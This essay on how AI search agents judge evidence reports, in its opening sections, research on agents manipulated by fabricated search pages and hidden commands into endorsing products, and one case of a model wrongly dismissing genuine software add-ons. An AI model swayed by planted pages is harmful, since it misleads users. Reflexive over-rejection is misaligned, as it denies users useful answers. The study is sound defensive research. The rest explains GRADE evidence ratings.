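Someone who knows which signals a model relies on can imitate them. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents recommend a product or service because of manipulated search results. They used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one to three of the search results for each question with fabricated pages. They ran the tests offline, so none of these pages reached the public web.

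Across 13 models, agents endorsed the promoted product or service in 13.4% of manipulated cases on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-5.4 mini did in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%. Each agent's first search always returned manipulated results, so the rate on the open web would also depend on how often such pages rank highly.

Agents resisted hidden commands much better than false evidence. Commands hidden in a page led them to endorse the product or service in 0.3% of cases on average, compared with 37% for the most effective kind of false evidence. A security prompt that told agents to scrutinise and cross-check sources lowered the overall endorsement rate in all three models that received it, but Gemini 3 Flash still endorsed the product or service in about a quarter of cases.

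In tests of Gemini 3 Flash, repeating one source made almost no difference, but adding sources that seemed independent raised the endorsement rate from 39% with one source to 77% with three. Schuster and colleagues found a large effect from plain copies, but they used older models and allowed no search or reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash may be better at ignoring an obvious copy, but it still seems to treat several different-looking sites as separate evidence, even when one person could have written them all.

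A low endorsement rate can come from good judgement or from rejecting too much. Chen and colleagues also asked two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent program. With genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten cases and wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight. With manipulated results, it rejected all ten fabricated add-ons, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted all ten. Claude's rejections are therefore little evidence that it could tell fabricated add-ons from genuine ones. In small checks on another agent program and on ordinary developer tools, Claude did not dismiss genuine products, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

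### Why filters for commands are not enough

Much work on protecting agents from malicious web pages concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a page. Developers' written rules also address this danger. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gave web pages and other tool outputs no authority by default, so a model should treat instructions in them as information. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a similar rule for documents, search results and tool outputs. It also asks Claude to use judgement about such material and to be more sceptical of unreliable websites than of well-established programming tools.

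These rules determine whom a model should obey, but the model still has to decide what to believe. Schlichtkrull argues that a filter for hidden commands cannot solve this problem, because a false claim need not contain a command. In one of his examples, a website sells airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent looking for cheap tickets should buy there if the promise is true, but the same words are a scam if it is a lie. The filter finds nothing suspicious in either case. The agent also cannot refuse to be persuaded by web pages, since it searches in order to learn from them.

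As a remedy, Schlichtkrull proposes that agents check facts as journalists do. An agent would first decide which claims are worth checking, given the stakes and the effort required. It would then look for evidence elsewhere, investigate the source, decide whether to believe the claim, and explain that decision to the user. To check the seller's claim that the extract makes tablets unnecessary, it would search for trials in which people stopped taking tablets. A database of existing fact-checks could save much of this work, because misleading claims often recur.

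He tested the idea on the 19 models and 60 misleading documents from his earlier experiment. With nothing added, the models accepted an average of 88% of the documents for a summary. This fell to 39% when he added a sentence refuting the document, 15% when he added a critical description of its source, and 5% when he added both. Describing the source helped more than refuting the document, which fits fact-checkers' preference for lateral reading.

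But Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings himself, so the models didn't have to find them. Every document was also misleading, so a model could have scored perfectly by rejecting anything that came with a warning. An agent on the web would have to produce the warnings itself and avoid attaching them to honest pages.

Schlichtkrull reports that the best automated systems at the time correctly judged 60% to 65% of real-world claims. Suppose a system gives only two verdicts and is right 62% of the time for both true and false claims. A verdict of "true" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.62 divided by 0.38, or about 1.6, which raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.2 to only 0.29. Stronger models may now do better, but an agent needs to know its checker's error rate to decide how much to rely on its verdicts.

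### Whether cited pages support the claims

An agent can choose good sources and still misreport them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested this on the generated summaries that Google shows above many search results. They submitted 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 individual claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4% of all claims conflicted with the cited pages, and another 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve.

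The results for health questions were much worse. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 questions in September 2026 and estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them. For example, one overview told the parent of a child who had bumped their head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

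The two figures are not directly comparable. Agnoli and colleagues used long, conversational questions, averaging 44 words, and judged whole statements, which may contain several claims that each need support. Their automatic checker was also stricter than human readers, although the 56.7% is corrected for its errors. These differences may explain part of the gap, but the health result is still a reason not to apply the 11% figure to medical questions.

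Citations were also scarcer where mistakes could do more harm. Overviews had no citations for 6.4% of the questions that the researchers classed as low risk and 17.6% of those they classed as high risk, which included possible emergencies.

Amani and colleagues studied chatbots that search the web and found that the citation directly after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time, depending on the system and setting. Other pages cited in the same answer supported many of the remaining claims, so a reader who checked only the nearest link could wrongly conclude that a claim had no support.

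Better sources would not necessarily fix this. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether they supported the claims. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its citations supported it. A model can give a correct answer but cite a page that doesn't support it, or accurately repeat a page that is wrong.

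An agent needs to open the pages that a generated summary cites before relying on the summary. For example, a summary might cite a systematic review for the claim that a plant extract is safe to take with blood pressure tablets, even though none of the trials in the review tested that combination.

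## How GRADE rates the certainty of evidence

An agent reading a systematic review still has to decide how strongly to believe its findings. Reviewers and guideline panels in medicine use GRADE to make this judgment. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, an informal group began the work in 2000 to address the shortcomings of existing grading systems. The evidence pyramid, a common older tool, ranked studies by design alone, usually with expert opinion at the bottom and systematic reviews at the top.

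A GRADE rating applies to a body of evidence on one outcome, not to a paper or a publisher. The same trials can give high certainty that a drug relieves pain but low certainty about whether it causes heart attacks, because every participant reported their pain and only a few had a heart attack. Certainty of evidence is the reviewers' confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a stated range. They rate it high, moderate, low or very low.

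Core GRADE, a seven-part series in the medical journal *BMJ*, sets out the essentials of GRADE for comparing one treatment with one alternative. In *Why Core GRADE is needed*, Guyatt (2025) presents the series as a remedy for 20 years of scattered and partly outdated guidance. According to Cochrane (2025), the GRADE working group's official source is a separate manual, the GRADE Book. The group nevertheless defines certainty as Core GRADE does (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, *GRADE Certainty Ratings*).

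### The question and the threshold

Reviewers first state a question in four parts: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed guidance on this step. In the supplement case, "Does the extract work?" could refer to at least two comparisons: the extract plus the woman's tablet against the tablet alone, or the extract alone against the tablet. A trial that compares the extract with a dummy pill in people who take no tablet tests neither directly.

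The outcomes should be those that matter to the people affected, whether or not anyone has measured them. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) suggests scoring each outcome from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means it is critical to the decision. It also keeps a row in the evidence table for every chosen outcome, even if no study measured it. For the woman, stroke would score near the top of the scale, and its row would be empty.

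Reviewers next choose a threshold. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two options. Reviewers can use zero and ask whether the treatment has any effect, or use the smallest difference that patients would consider important. The second option requires absolute numbers, because halving a risk could mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

Reviewers then compare the best estimate of the effect with the smallest important difference. If the estimate is larger, they rate their certainty that the effect is important. If it is smaller, they rate their certainty that the treatment makes little or no difference.

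### Where the rating starts

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. In observational studies, researchers compare people who did and did not receive a treatment without assigning it, so the two groups may differ in ways that statistical adjustment does not fully remove (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 4*).

GRADE makes an exception for harms that rarely occur without the treatment. One study of more than 97,000 colonoscopy patients identified everyone who was admitted to hospital with bleeding or a perforated bowel within 30 days. It found 1.64 cases of bleeding and 0.85 perforations per 1,000 patients. These injuries rarely happen in any given month without the procedure, so the study's estimates are as trustworthy as a rigorous trial's, even though it had no comparison group.

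From the starting level, reviewers consider five reasons to rate the evidence down. Each usually costs one level, but serious problems can cost more.

### Flawed, conflicting and mismatched studies

*Risk of bias* is the risk that the way researchers ran a study pushed its result in one direction. This can happen if participants know which treatment they are getting, or if many of them drop out. The risk can differ between outcomes in the same study, because knowing the treatment may affect how participants rate their pain but not whether researchers record a death.

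Reviewers label each study as low or high risk and check how much the high-risk studies contribute to the combined estimate. If those studies carry most of the weight (Guyatt and colleagues suggest cut-offs between 55% and 65%), reviewers usually rate down. Otherwise, they don't rate down. They use all the studies if the high-risk and low-risk studies have similar results, and only the low-risk studies if the results differ substantially.

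For example, one review combined nine trials of corticosteroids, a type of anti-inflammatory drug, in patients hospitalized with pneumonia. The drugs appeared to shorten hospital stays by 4.4 days in the six trials at high risk of bias, but by only one day in the three at low risk. The reviewers relied on the low-risk trials, which included most of the patients. An agent that averaged all nine would have overstated the benefit.

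*Inconsistency* means unexplained differences between studies' results. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical sets of four trials, in each of which the treatment reduces risk by about a quarter overall. In one set, every trial finds a reduction of between 24% and 29%. In the other, two trials find that the treatment cuts risk by more than half, and two find that it raises risk by 17% and 25%. An agent that read only the averages would rate the two sets as equally convincing.

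To judge inconsistency, reviewers look at how far apart the estimates are, how much their plausible ranges overlap, and whether they fall on the same side of the threshold. In 13 trials of an anaesthetic technique for knee replacement, pain fell by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale. Twelve of the trials favoured the technique, so reviewers asking whether it relieves pain at all would not rate down. But if the smallest important difference is 10 points, five trials fall short and eight reach it, so reviewers asking whether the relief is important would rate down.

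If the results conflict, reviewers check whether a difference they predicted in advance, such as one between older and younger patients, explains the conflict. If the explanation is credible, they rate the evidence for each group separately.

*Indirectness* is a mismatch between the question and what researchers studied. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of antibody drugs for covid-19, which reduced deaths in trials in 2020 and 2021. Laboratory tests later showed that the drugs were much less effective at neutralising new variants of the virus. Nobody had tested the drugs in patients with those variants, so a World Health Organization panel treated the earlier trials as very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against using the drugs.

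### Imprecision

A study's estimate may be too high or too low by chance. Reviewers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies. If the interval crosses the threshold, they rate down for *imprecision*.

Guyatt and colleagues illustrate this rule with another result on corticosteroids for pneumonia. The review they use estimated 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with the drugs than without them, and the interval ran from 52 fewer to 6 fewer.

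Suppose reviewers decide that the smallest important difference is 10 deaths per 1,000. The estimate of 29 is larger, so they rate their certainty that the drugs prevent an important number of deaths. But the true number could plausibly be as low as 6, which is too small to be important, so they rate it down. If the smallest important difference is 5, the whole interval exceeds it and they do not rate down.

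| Claim about corticosteroids | Does the interval cross the threshold? | Certainty, if there are no other problems | Probability from the interval alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| They prevent some deaths | No | High | 99% |
| They prevent more than 5 deaths per 1,000 | No | High | 98% |
| They prevent more than 10 deaths per 1,000 | Yes | Moderate | 95% |

The data are the same in every row, and only the claim changes. A certainty rating therefore always applies to a stated claim. An agent that reports "moderate-certainty evidence for corticosteroids" has left out the claim being rated.

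The last column, which is not part of GRADE, treats the interval as a bell curve centred on 29 and assumes the agent knows nothing else about the drugs. Moving the threshold from 5 to 10 lowers the probability by only three percentage points but lowers the certainty rating by a whole level. If the threshold were 28, the estimate would still exceed it, but the probability would be only 53%. An agent that needs a probability can therefore learn more from the interval than from the level, though the interval reflects only chance and none of the other problems.

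Reviewers can rate down one or two levels for imprecision, and Guyatt and colleagues suggest choosing by asking which plain sentence best fits the evidence. Reviewers say a treatment "improves" an outcome when certainty is high, "likely improves" it when certainty is moderate, and "may improve" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, they say that they are very uncertain. For a threshold of 28 deaths, "may" would fit the evidence better than "likely", so rating down two levels would make sense.

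Reviewers also usually lower the certainty rating by two levels when the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. A review of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, compared a reduced dose of corticosteroids with the standard dose. It estimated 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with the reduced dose, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more.

A small study can also seem precise by luck. Early studies sometimes report very large effects that later ones fail to reproduce, so if a treatment appears to cut a risk by more than 30% or 40%, reviewers check whether the studies include enough people in total. The total should be at least the number that a single well-planned trial would need to detect a modest effect. For instance, a trial needs about 2,000 people in each group to detect a fall in risk from 10% to 7.5%, with a 5% chance of a false positive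 and a 20% chance of missing a real effect.

Clarity Research's question-and-answer page, *Core GRADE*, applies this check to a single trial with a handful of events in the comparison group and one in the treatment group. The reviewer who asked about the trial worried that GRADE would rate it too highly because the interval excluded zero effect. The answer was that the certainty was clearly low and quite possibly very low.

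### Missing studies and large effects

*Publication bias* arises when researchers or companies don't publish disappointing results. Guyatt and colleagues cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they had been positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared favourable, although the agency judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

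Reviewers often cannot tell what is missing, so they look for warning signs. They are suspicious when all the studies are small and companies paid for most of them, as with 11 trials of flavonoids, a group of plant compounds, for treating haemorrhoids. With ten or more studies, reviewers can also check whether small studies report larger benefits than big ones. That pattern may mean that small studies with poor results went unpublished, or that the small studies were less carefully run.

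Reviewers can rate observational evidence up if it shows a large effect and has no serious problems, because a hidden difference between the groups is unlikely to be strong enough to explain such a large effect. They consider adding one level if a treatment or exposure more than doubles a risk or cuts it by more than half, and two levels if it raises the risk more than fivefold or cuts it by more than 80%. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which justifies one extra level.

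An effect that grows with the dose can also raise certainty, but another factor can produce the same pattern. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. The cause was smoking, and heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

### Rating the evidence on the extract

Suppose that 3 points is the smallest important difference in blood pressure. Suppose also that the 11 trials in the systematic review were well run and agreed with one another, and that nobody suspects missing studies. The review found a reduction of 4 points, with a plausible range of 2 to 6.

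| Claim | Reasons to rate down | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The extract lowers blood pressure in adults aged 18 to 45 who take no tablet | None | High |
| It lowers their blood pressure by more than 3 points | Imprecision | Moderate |
| Adding it to the woman's tablet would lower her blood pressure by more than 3 points | Imprecision, indirectness | Low |
| It would protect her from stroke as well as her tablet does | Severe indirectness | Very low |

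In the third row, the fact that nobody in the trials took a tablet may be a bigger problem than the woman's age. Guyatt and colleagues point out that differences in age seldom change a treatment's effect enough to justify rating down. In the last row, the population, comparison and outcome all differ from those in the question. The trials compared the extract with a dummy pill and measured blood pressure instead of strokes.

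If the supplement's sellers paid for most of the trials, publication bias is also a concern. The trials averaged only 82 people each, so in that case the agent should consider lowering the first three ratings by another level.

The small trial's plausible range of effects includes zero, so the agent should rate down the certainty at least once. "The extract may lower blood pressure" describes this result better than "the extract likely lowers blood pressure", and this suggests that the certainty is low. "May" also fits the probability of 0.5 that the agent calculated earlier.

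The mouse study used a different species and dose from those in the question, so it is very indirect evidence at best. The blog contains no research of its own, so it has nothing to rate.

Another careful reviewer might assign different levels. *When probiotics guidelines differ* explains that panels using GRADE can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, partly because they disagree about how much to rate down for each problem. Schünemann and colleagues value GRADE for making judgements explicit, though they don't expect it to remove judgement. An agent should therefore record its reasons along with the level, so that someone who disagrees can identify which judgement they dispute.

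### What an agent can use

An agent can adopt GRADE's practice of writing down a claim, including its population, comparison, outcome and threshold, before judging the evidence. This would stop it from using a trial in young adults without tablets to justify switching off a 74-year-old's reminder.

An agent can also use reviewers' published ratings, provided it keeps each rating attached to its claim. The reviewers rated the evidence for their own question, so the agent has to judge indirectness again for its user's question.

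The rest of the method is harder to transfer because GRADE depends on a systematic search. The GRADE Working Group says that anyone claiming to use GRADE should consider every domain, base their evidence tables on systematic reviews, and describe how they found and appraised the evidence. An agent that reads three abstracts and labels the result "moderate certainty" is using GRADE's vocabulary without following its method.

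Inconsistency and publication bias are especially hard to judge from a quick search, because both depend on studies the agent may not have seen. Under GRADE, reviewers do not rate down for inconsistency when only one eligible study exists. An agent that stops searching after one favourable trial may wrongly apply the same rule and miss other trials that contradict it. A search engine that ranks favourable trials first would have a similar effect to publication bias, even if every trial had been published.

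Rapid reviews, which researchers conduct when time is short, are the closest match to an agent's search. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and Devane (2024) recommend using GRADE in full for them, but these reviews still follow systematic and reproducible methods. An agent could move towards that standard by searching research databases, recording its search terms and screening every result by stated criteria. If it only has time for a quick web search, it can work through the five domains, but it should mark inconsistency and publication bias as unchecked rather than free of problems.

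The agent also needs to confirm that the studies exist. The risk-of-bias questions that Guyatt and colleagues list cover random assignment, missing data and similar matters, but not whether the trial took place. A planted web page could describe an imaginary trial with perfect methods, and an agent that graded the trial without checking this first might rate it highly.

### Pages that GRADE does not cover

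Many of an agent's decisions depend on pages that report no research, such as price pages, forum posts and software manuals, and GRADE has no rule for these. Its starting levels depend on a study's design, and its later steps apply to an estimate of the effect of a treatment or something similar. An agent checking what a bottle costs today has no effect to estimate.

The seller's website is poor evidence that the extract works but probably the best evidence of its price. If the agent rated every page not backed by a trial as very low certainty, it could never establish what a bottle costs or whether the woman can return it. It should consider whether the seller has a reason to misstate the price and whether the page is up to date, then check the total at the checkout.

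For a software manual, the agent should check who wrote it and whether it covers the installed version. A version mismatch resembles GRADE's indirectness, since accurate instructions for one version may delete the wrong files in another. But the agent can often test the command on a copy of the files, which is quicker and more informative than grading the manual.

A forum post is a witness's report, so the agent can estimate its likelihood ratio. If a customer writes that the shop refused a refund, the agent should ask how likely such a post would be if the shop normally honoured its returns policy. A post from someone who felt dizzy after taking the extract with a blood pressure tablet cannot show that the combination caused the dizziness, because people also feel dizzy for other reasons. But it is a good reason to look for safety studies of the combination before placing the order.

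## Whether evidence grades predict which findings last

An agent that gives high-certainty findings more weight than low-certainty ones assumes that GRADE ratings sort findings correctly. Researchers can seldom check this directly, because the exact effect of most treatments is unknown. Instead, they test whether early estimates stay stable, since later trials should not move an estimate far if it was close to the truth.

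### Grading the evidence of earlier years

Gartlehner, Dobrescu, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, applied this test to 50 bodies of evidence from Cochrane systematic reviews. Each contained more than eight randomised trials, and the Cochrane reviewers had rated them all high. For each one, Gartlehner and colleagues pooled the results available at earlier points, for instance when only the first four or six trials existed, which gave them 160 partial bodies of evidence.

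Thirteen professional reviewers graded the evidence with a US government agency's version of GRADE, without knowing the final results. Two reviewers graded each item separately and then settled any differences. Their agreement before then was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

An early estimate counted as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed, meaning that either both estimates clearly differed from zero or neither did. The researchers tried three definitions of "similar". They compared the results with a survey that had asked 208 people who produce or use reviews how often findings at each grade would last.

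| Grade | Number | Share expected to last | Share that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | At least 86% | 71% to 76% |
| Moderate | 68 | A range including 71% | In line with expectations |
| Low | 51 | At most 60% | More than 60% |
| Very low | 24 | At most 33% | At least 54% |

Based on the survey's figures, the odds of lasting should be at least 12 times as high for findings graded high as for those graded very low. Under the strictest definition of "similar", the observed odds were only about twice as high.

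Gartlehner and colleagues also calculated a concordance index, which measures how often a finding that lasted had a better grade than one that didn't, counting ties as half. Random grades would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1. The reviewers' grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on the definition.

The choice of sample probably made low grades look too pessimistic. The sample included only bodies of evidence that ended up with a high rating, so it left out treatments that looked good in three trials and then failed, and questions where the evidence stayed weak. An agent that finds low-certainty evidence today doesn't know whether that evidence will later earn a high rating. The final estimates also included the early trials, so they were bound to resemble the early estimates to some extent.

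The shortfall among high grades could easily be chance. Only 17 partial bodies of evidence received a high grade, and 12 or 13 of them were stable, two or three fewer than the survey implied. Also, nearly half of the graders had used GRADE in five reviews or fewer.

Stability is also an imperfect measure of truth. Ten trials that share a flaw can agree with one another for decades. GRADE now defines certainty by a threshold or range, so an estimate can shrink by a third and still support the claim that reviewers rated, but a test of stability might count that change as a failure.

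*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* concludes that many low and very low grades are too strict. Two of the investigators belonged to the GRADE Working Group, so hostility to the system is unlikely to explain this conclusion. *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, a conference abstract by Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues on the same experiment, still calls GRADE a suitable way to convey uncertainty.

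### Reviews and their updates

Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, compared the evidence ratings in 207 pairs of Cochrane reviews and their later updates, so they didn't need to reconstruct earlier assessments. Ratings rose from low or very low to moderate or high about twice as often as they fell (a ratio of 2.1, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 4.1). No rating fell from high or moderate to very low.

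This result is easy to overinterpret. The statistical test compares how many ratings moved in each direction, so it depends partly on how many reviews started on each side. A better rating also doesn't show that the old estimate was wrong. Data from another thousand patients may narrow a confidence interval until it no longer crosses the threshold. Reviewers then stop rating down for imprecision, even though the estimate hasn't changed.

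The researchers therefore also compared the estimates themselves, in 192 pairs. They found no tendency for effects to shrink as the evidence improved, although one would be expected if weak evidence exaggerates benefits. They expressed each change as a ratio between the old and new effects, where 1 means no change. The average ratio was 1.02 both for reviews whose rating had risen into the upper two grades and for those whose rating had fallen out of them. The second group contained only 16 reviews, and its plausible range ran from 0.44 to 2.37, so the researchers could have missed a substantial exaggeration.

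Because large changes in opposite directions can produce an average near 1, Djulbegovic and colleagues also measured the size of the changes regardless of direction. The typical change was still similar across groups: a factor of 1.12 for reviews whose evidence grade rose, 1.21 for those whose grade fell and 1.13 for those whose grade stayed the same. In 71 pairs the update added only one trial, but the results were similar when the researchers accounted for the number of new trials.

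The two studies support using a grade as a rough guide to how settled the research is. They give an agent no reason to assume that a low-certainty estimate is too large, let alone that the treatment doesn't work. They also provide little evidence about observational studies, which Cochrane reviews seldom include. Djulbegovic and colleagues recall that observational research once suggested that hormone replacement therapy cut heart attacks by 40% to 50%, and that a large randomised trial then found the opposite. GRADE might separate randomised trials from observational studies much better than it separates one set of trials from another.

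*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, a follow-up by Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, much of the same team, shows more clearly which distinction between grades is useful. It covers 150 Cochrane reviews whose updates added new data, and reports how many kept the same direction of effect and the same statistical significance. The last column below, which is not from the study, shows how much more common each grade was among findings that lasted than among those that changed.

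| Original grade | Reviews | Unchanged after the update | Likelihood ratio for lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 27 (93%) | 4.4 |
| Moderate | 45 | 34 (76%) | 1.0 |
| Low | 48 | 31 (65%) | 0.6 |
| Very low | 28 | 21 (75%) | 1.0 |

A high grade was good evidence that a finding would last, but only two high-rated findings changed, so two more would have halved the ratio. A moderate or very low grade was almost no help in predicting whether a finding would last. However, this measure makes very weak evidence look more stable than it is, because a finding counts as unchanged when a tiny trial cannot show whether a treatment works and neither can the slightly larger review that replaces it. Estimates typically moved by a factor of 1.06 for high-certainty evidence and between 1.12 and 1.33 for the rest.

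A stricter measure again shows differences between the lower grades. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues also analysed 150 pairs in *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents true effects*, and counted an estimate as stable only if it stayed within 10% of its old value. The probability of stability fell by about 20% with each step down in grade. With a 5% margin, the pattern across the lower grades was less clear, but 53% of high-certainty estimates were stable, compared with 25% of all the others. High certainty differs clearly from the other grades on every measure, so an agent can rely on that difference more than on the one between low and very low.

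Most conclusions also survive an update, whatever their grade. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed Cochrane reviews published in 2010 and found changed conclusions in only 8 of 204 updates, though more than half of the 204 added no new trials to the main analysis.

None of these studies tests indirectness in the way an agent needs. Reviewers who update a review ask the same question as before, so a stable answer doesn't show that the answer applies to someone else. In the supplement case, the claim that the extract would protect the woman from stroke has very low certainty because no trial tested it. Since there is no finding that could last or change, the agent cannot justify switching off her reminder by reasoning that 75% of very-low-certainty findings last.

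### The argument that the rules lack a justification

Some critics would have predicted weak results like these. In a series that begins with Mercuri and Gafni (2018), *The evolution of GRADE (part 1)*, two health researchers went through successive versions of GRADE looking for a reason to accept its rules. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rating should change people's confidence in a treatment only if there is reason to think that the rules behind it produce accurate ratings.
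2. That reason could be theoretical, showing why the rules ought to work, or empirical, showing that they do.
3. GRADE's developers have given neither kind of reason for choosing these domains or for how much each one counts.
4. Users therefore have no good grounds yet for believing that GRADE leads to valid recommendations.

The third premise is the contested one. Mercuri and Gafni found no justification for it in the first three versions of GRADE, and in *The evolution of GRADE (part 3)* they conclude that later changes to terminology and procedures did little to justify it.

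Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018), in *Going from evidence to recommendations*, make the complaint more specific. If a painkiller trial failed to conceal who was taking the drug, reviewers might lower the rating from high to moderate. They might lower it by the same amount if the trial was properly blinded but its sponsor might have held back other results. Nobody has shown that these problems deserve equal weight. A step from high to moderate also need not mean the same loss of confidence as a step from moderate to low.

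Mercuri and colleagues also object to rating observational evidence up for large effects, such as a doubling of risk. They argue that hidden differences between groups can make an effect look smaller as well as larger than it is, and that nobody can say how large an effect unknown differences might produce.

The objection about prior belief matters most for an agent that updates by Bayes' theorem. GRADE can give a single excellent trial a high rating whether or not the treatment was plausible beforehand, because it has no step for entering a prior probability.

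GRADE's developers acknowledge that the system "does not remove the need for judgment", in a 2004 paper that Mercuri and colleagues quote. They say its purpose is to make reviewers consider the same issues each time and show their reasoning. The critics reply that any process is transparent if people write down their reasons, and that reviewers who already have the skill to judge each flaw don't need a points system.

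The evidence partly supports the way grades treat individual flaws. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite earlier research in which trials with inadequate or unclear random assignment exaggerated effects by 11%, and those with absent or unclear blinding by 13%. The 150 updated reviews also suggest that counting limitations is useful, since 93% of findings with no listed limitation were stable, compared with 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. But stability fell much more with the first limitation than with the second or third, which fits poorly with a system that usually lowers the grade by one level for each.

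Transparency is also worth less when an agent acts without a reader, because its written reasons then help only whoever investigates afterwards.

### Asking a model for the grade

Many claims that an agent meets have no published rating, so it may try to rate them itself. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested how well 22 open-weight models do this. He assembled 20,611 graded medical claims and asked the models to label a held-out set of 3,093 as high, moderate, low or very low. Excluding six models that gave unusable answers to the basic prompt, the median model chose the right label 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Showing the models eight worked examples didn't help.

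He then trained a simple formula to predict a claim's grade from the internal numbers each model computes while reading it. The formula was right about 47% of the time. Its median AUROC was 71.8, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. AUROC measures how reliably the formula ranks claims with a given grade above other claims.

The readout from the models' internal activity mostly picked up the vocabulary of particular sources, so it doesn't show that the models encode the strength of evidence but leave it out of their answers. A program that only counted words and fragments of words scored 78.9, and adding the models' internal activity lowered its score. The smallest of the 22 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the best readout. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the readout on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its score fell to 52.0, close to chance.

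The models also saw only a single sentence for each claim, without the underlying studies. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of individual trials, where the "grade" was a band of an automated risk-of-bias score. Even an experienced reviewer shown only the sentence "the drug reduced pain" could not have known whether the trial concealed its random assignments. Most of the high-grade claims were practices that later trials had overturned, so a model that knew about the reversal and answered "low" would have been marked wrong. The study is good evidence against trusting a grade that a small model produces from a bare claim, but it doesn't show how well a model can grade studies it has read.

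### Models that read the trial

The studies closest to that situation test one part of GRADE, the risk of bias in a single trial. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on the methods sections of 75 trials that Cochrane reviewers had already assessed. It matched the reviewers' overall verdict on 50.7% of the trials, compared with 37.1% expected from random assessment. After allowing for chance, agreement was 0.215 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On random assignment alone, it matched the reviewers 78.7% of the time. When the researchers repeated the test, ChatGPT gave the same overall verdict as before on 74.7% of the trials.

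In 30 of the 37 disagreements, ChatGPT gave a lower risk rating than the reviewers did. Of the 24 trials it rated low risk, the reviewers had rated only seven low and 12 high. Its high-risk ratings were much more reliable, since the reviewers agreed with 28 of the 30. Rating every trial high risk would have matched the reviewers on 71% of the trials, well above ChatGPT's score, but would not have identified any of the low-risk ones.

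Human reviewers are an inconsistent standard for comparison. Rose and colleagues cite estimates of agreement between them that range from 16% to 81%. The Cochrane reviewers could also consult trial protocols and other documents, while ChatGPT had only the methods section.

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet assess 40 trials with RoB 2, a newer, more structured tool that breaks each judgement into smaller questions. Claude took about two minutes per trial, compared with half an hour for a person. Its overall verdicts matched the Cochrane reviewers' for 57.5% of trials in which the reviewers assessed the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and for 70% of those in which they assessed the effect of sticking to it.

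Claude did better on the small questions, answering 83% of them as the human reviewers had. It sometimes found the right passage but still answered wrongly. In one case it extracted a statement that a psychologist had generated the random list in Excel, then recorded that there was no information about how the list was made. When Huang and colleagues ignored Claude's verdicts and applied the tool's official rules to its answers to the small questions, accuracy in the second group rose from 70% to 90%. All 20 trials in that group were high risk, so the gain doesn't show that Claude could tell good trials from bad. But it does suggest that an agent should use a fixed rule to combine its answers where one exists.

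Software has made uneven progress on the other domains. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to the end of 2025, describes one specialised program that was 97% accurate on imprecision but 73% accurate on risk of bias. Another scored 0.78 out of 1 on risk of bias and 0.31 on inconsistency. The programs faced different tests, so their scores aren't comparable. It makes sense that imprecision is easier to assess, because checking whether an interval crosses a threshold is arithmetic.

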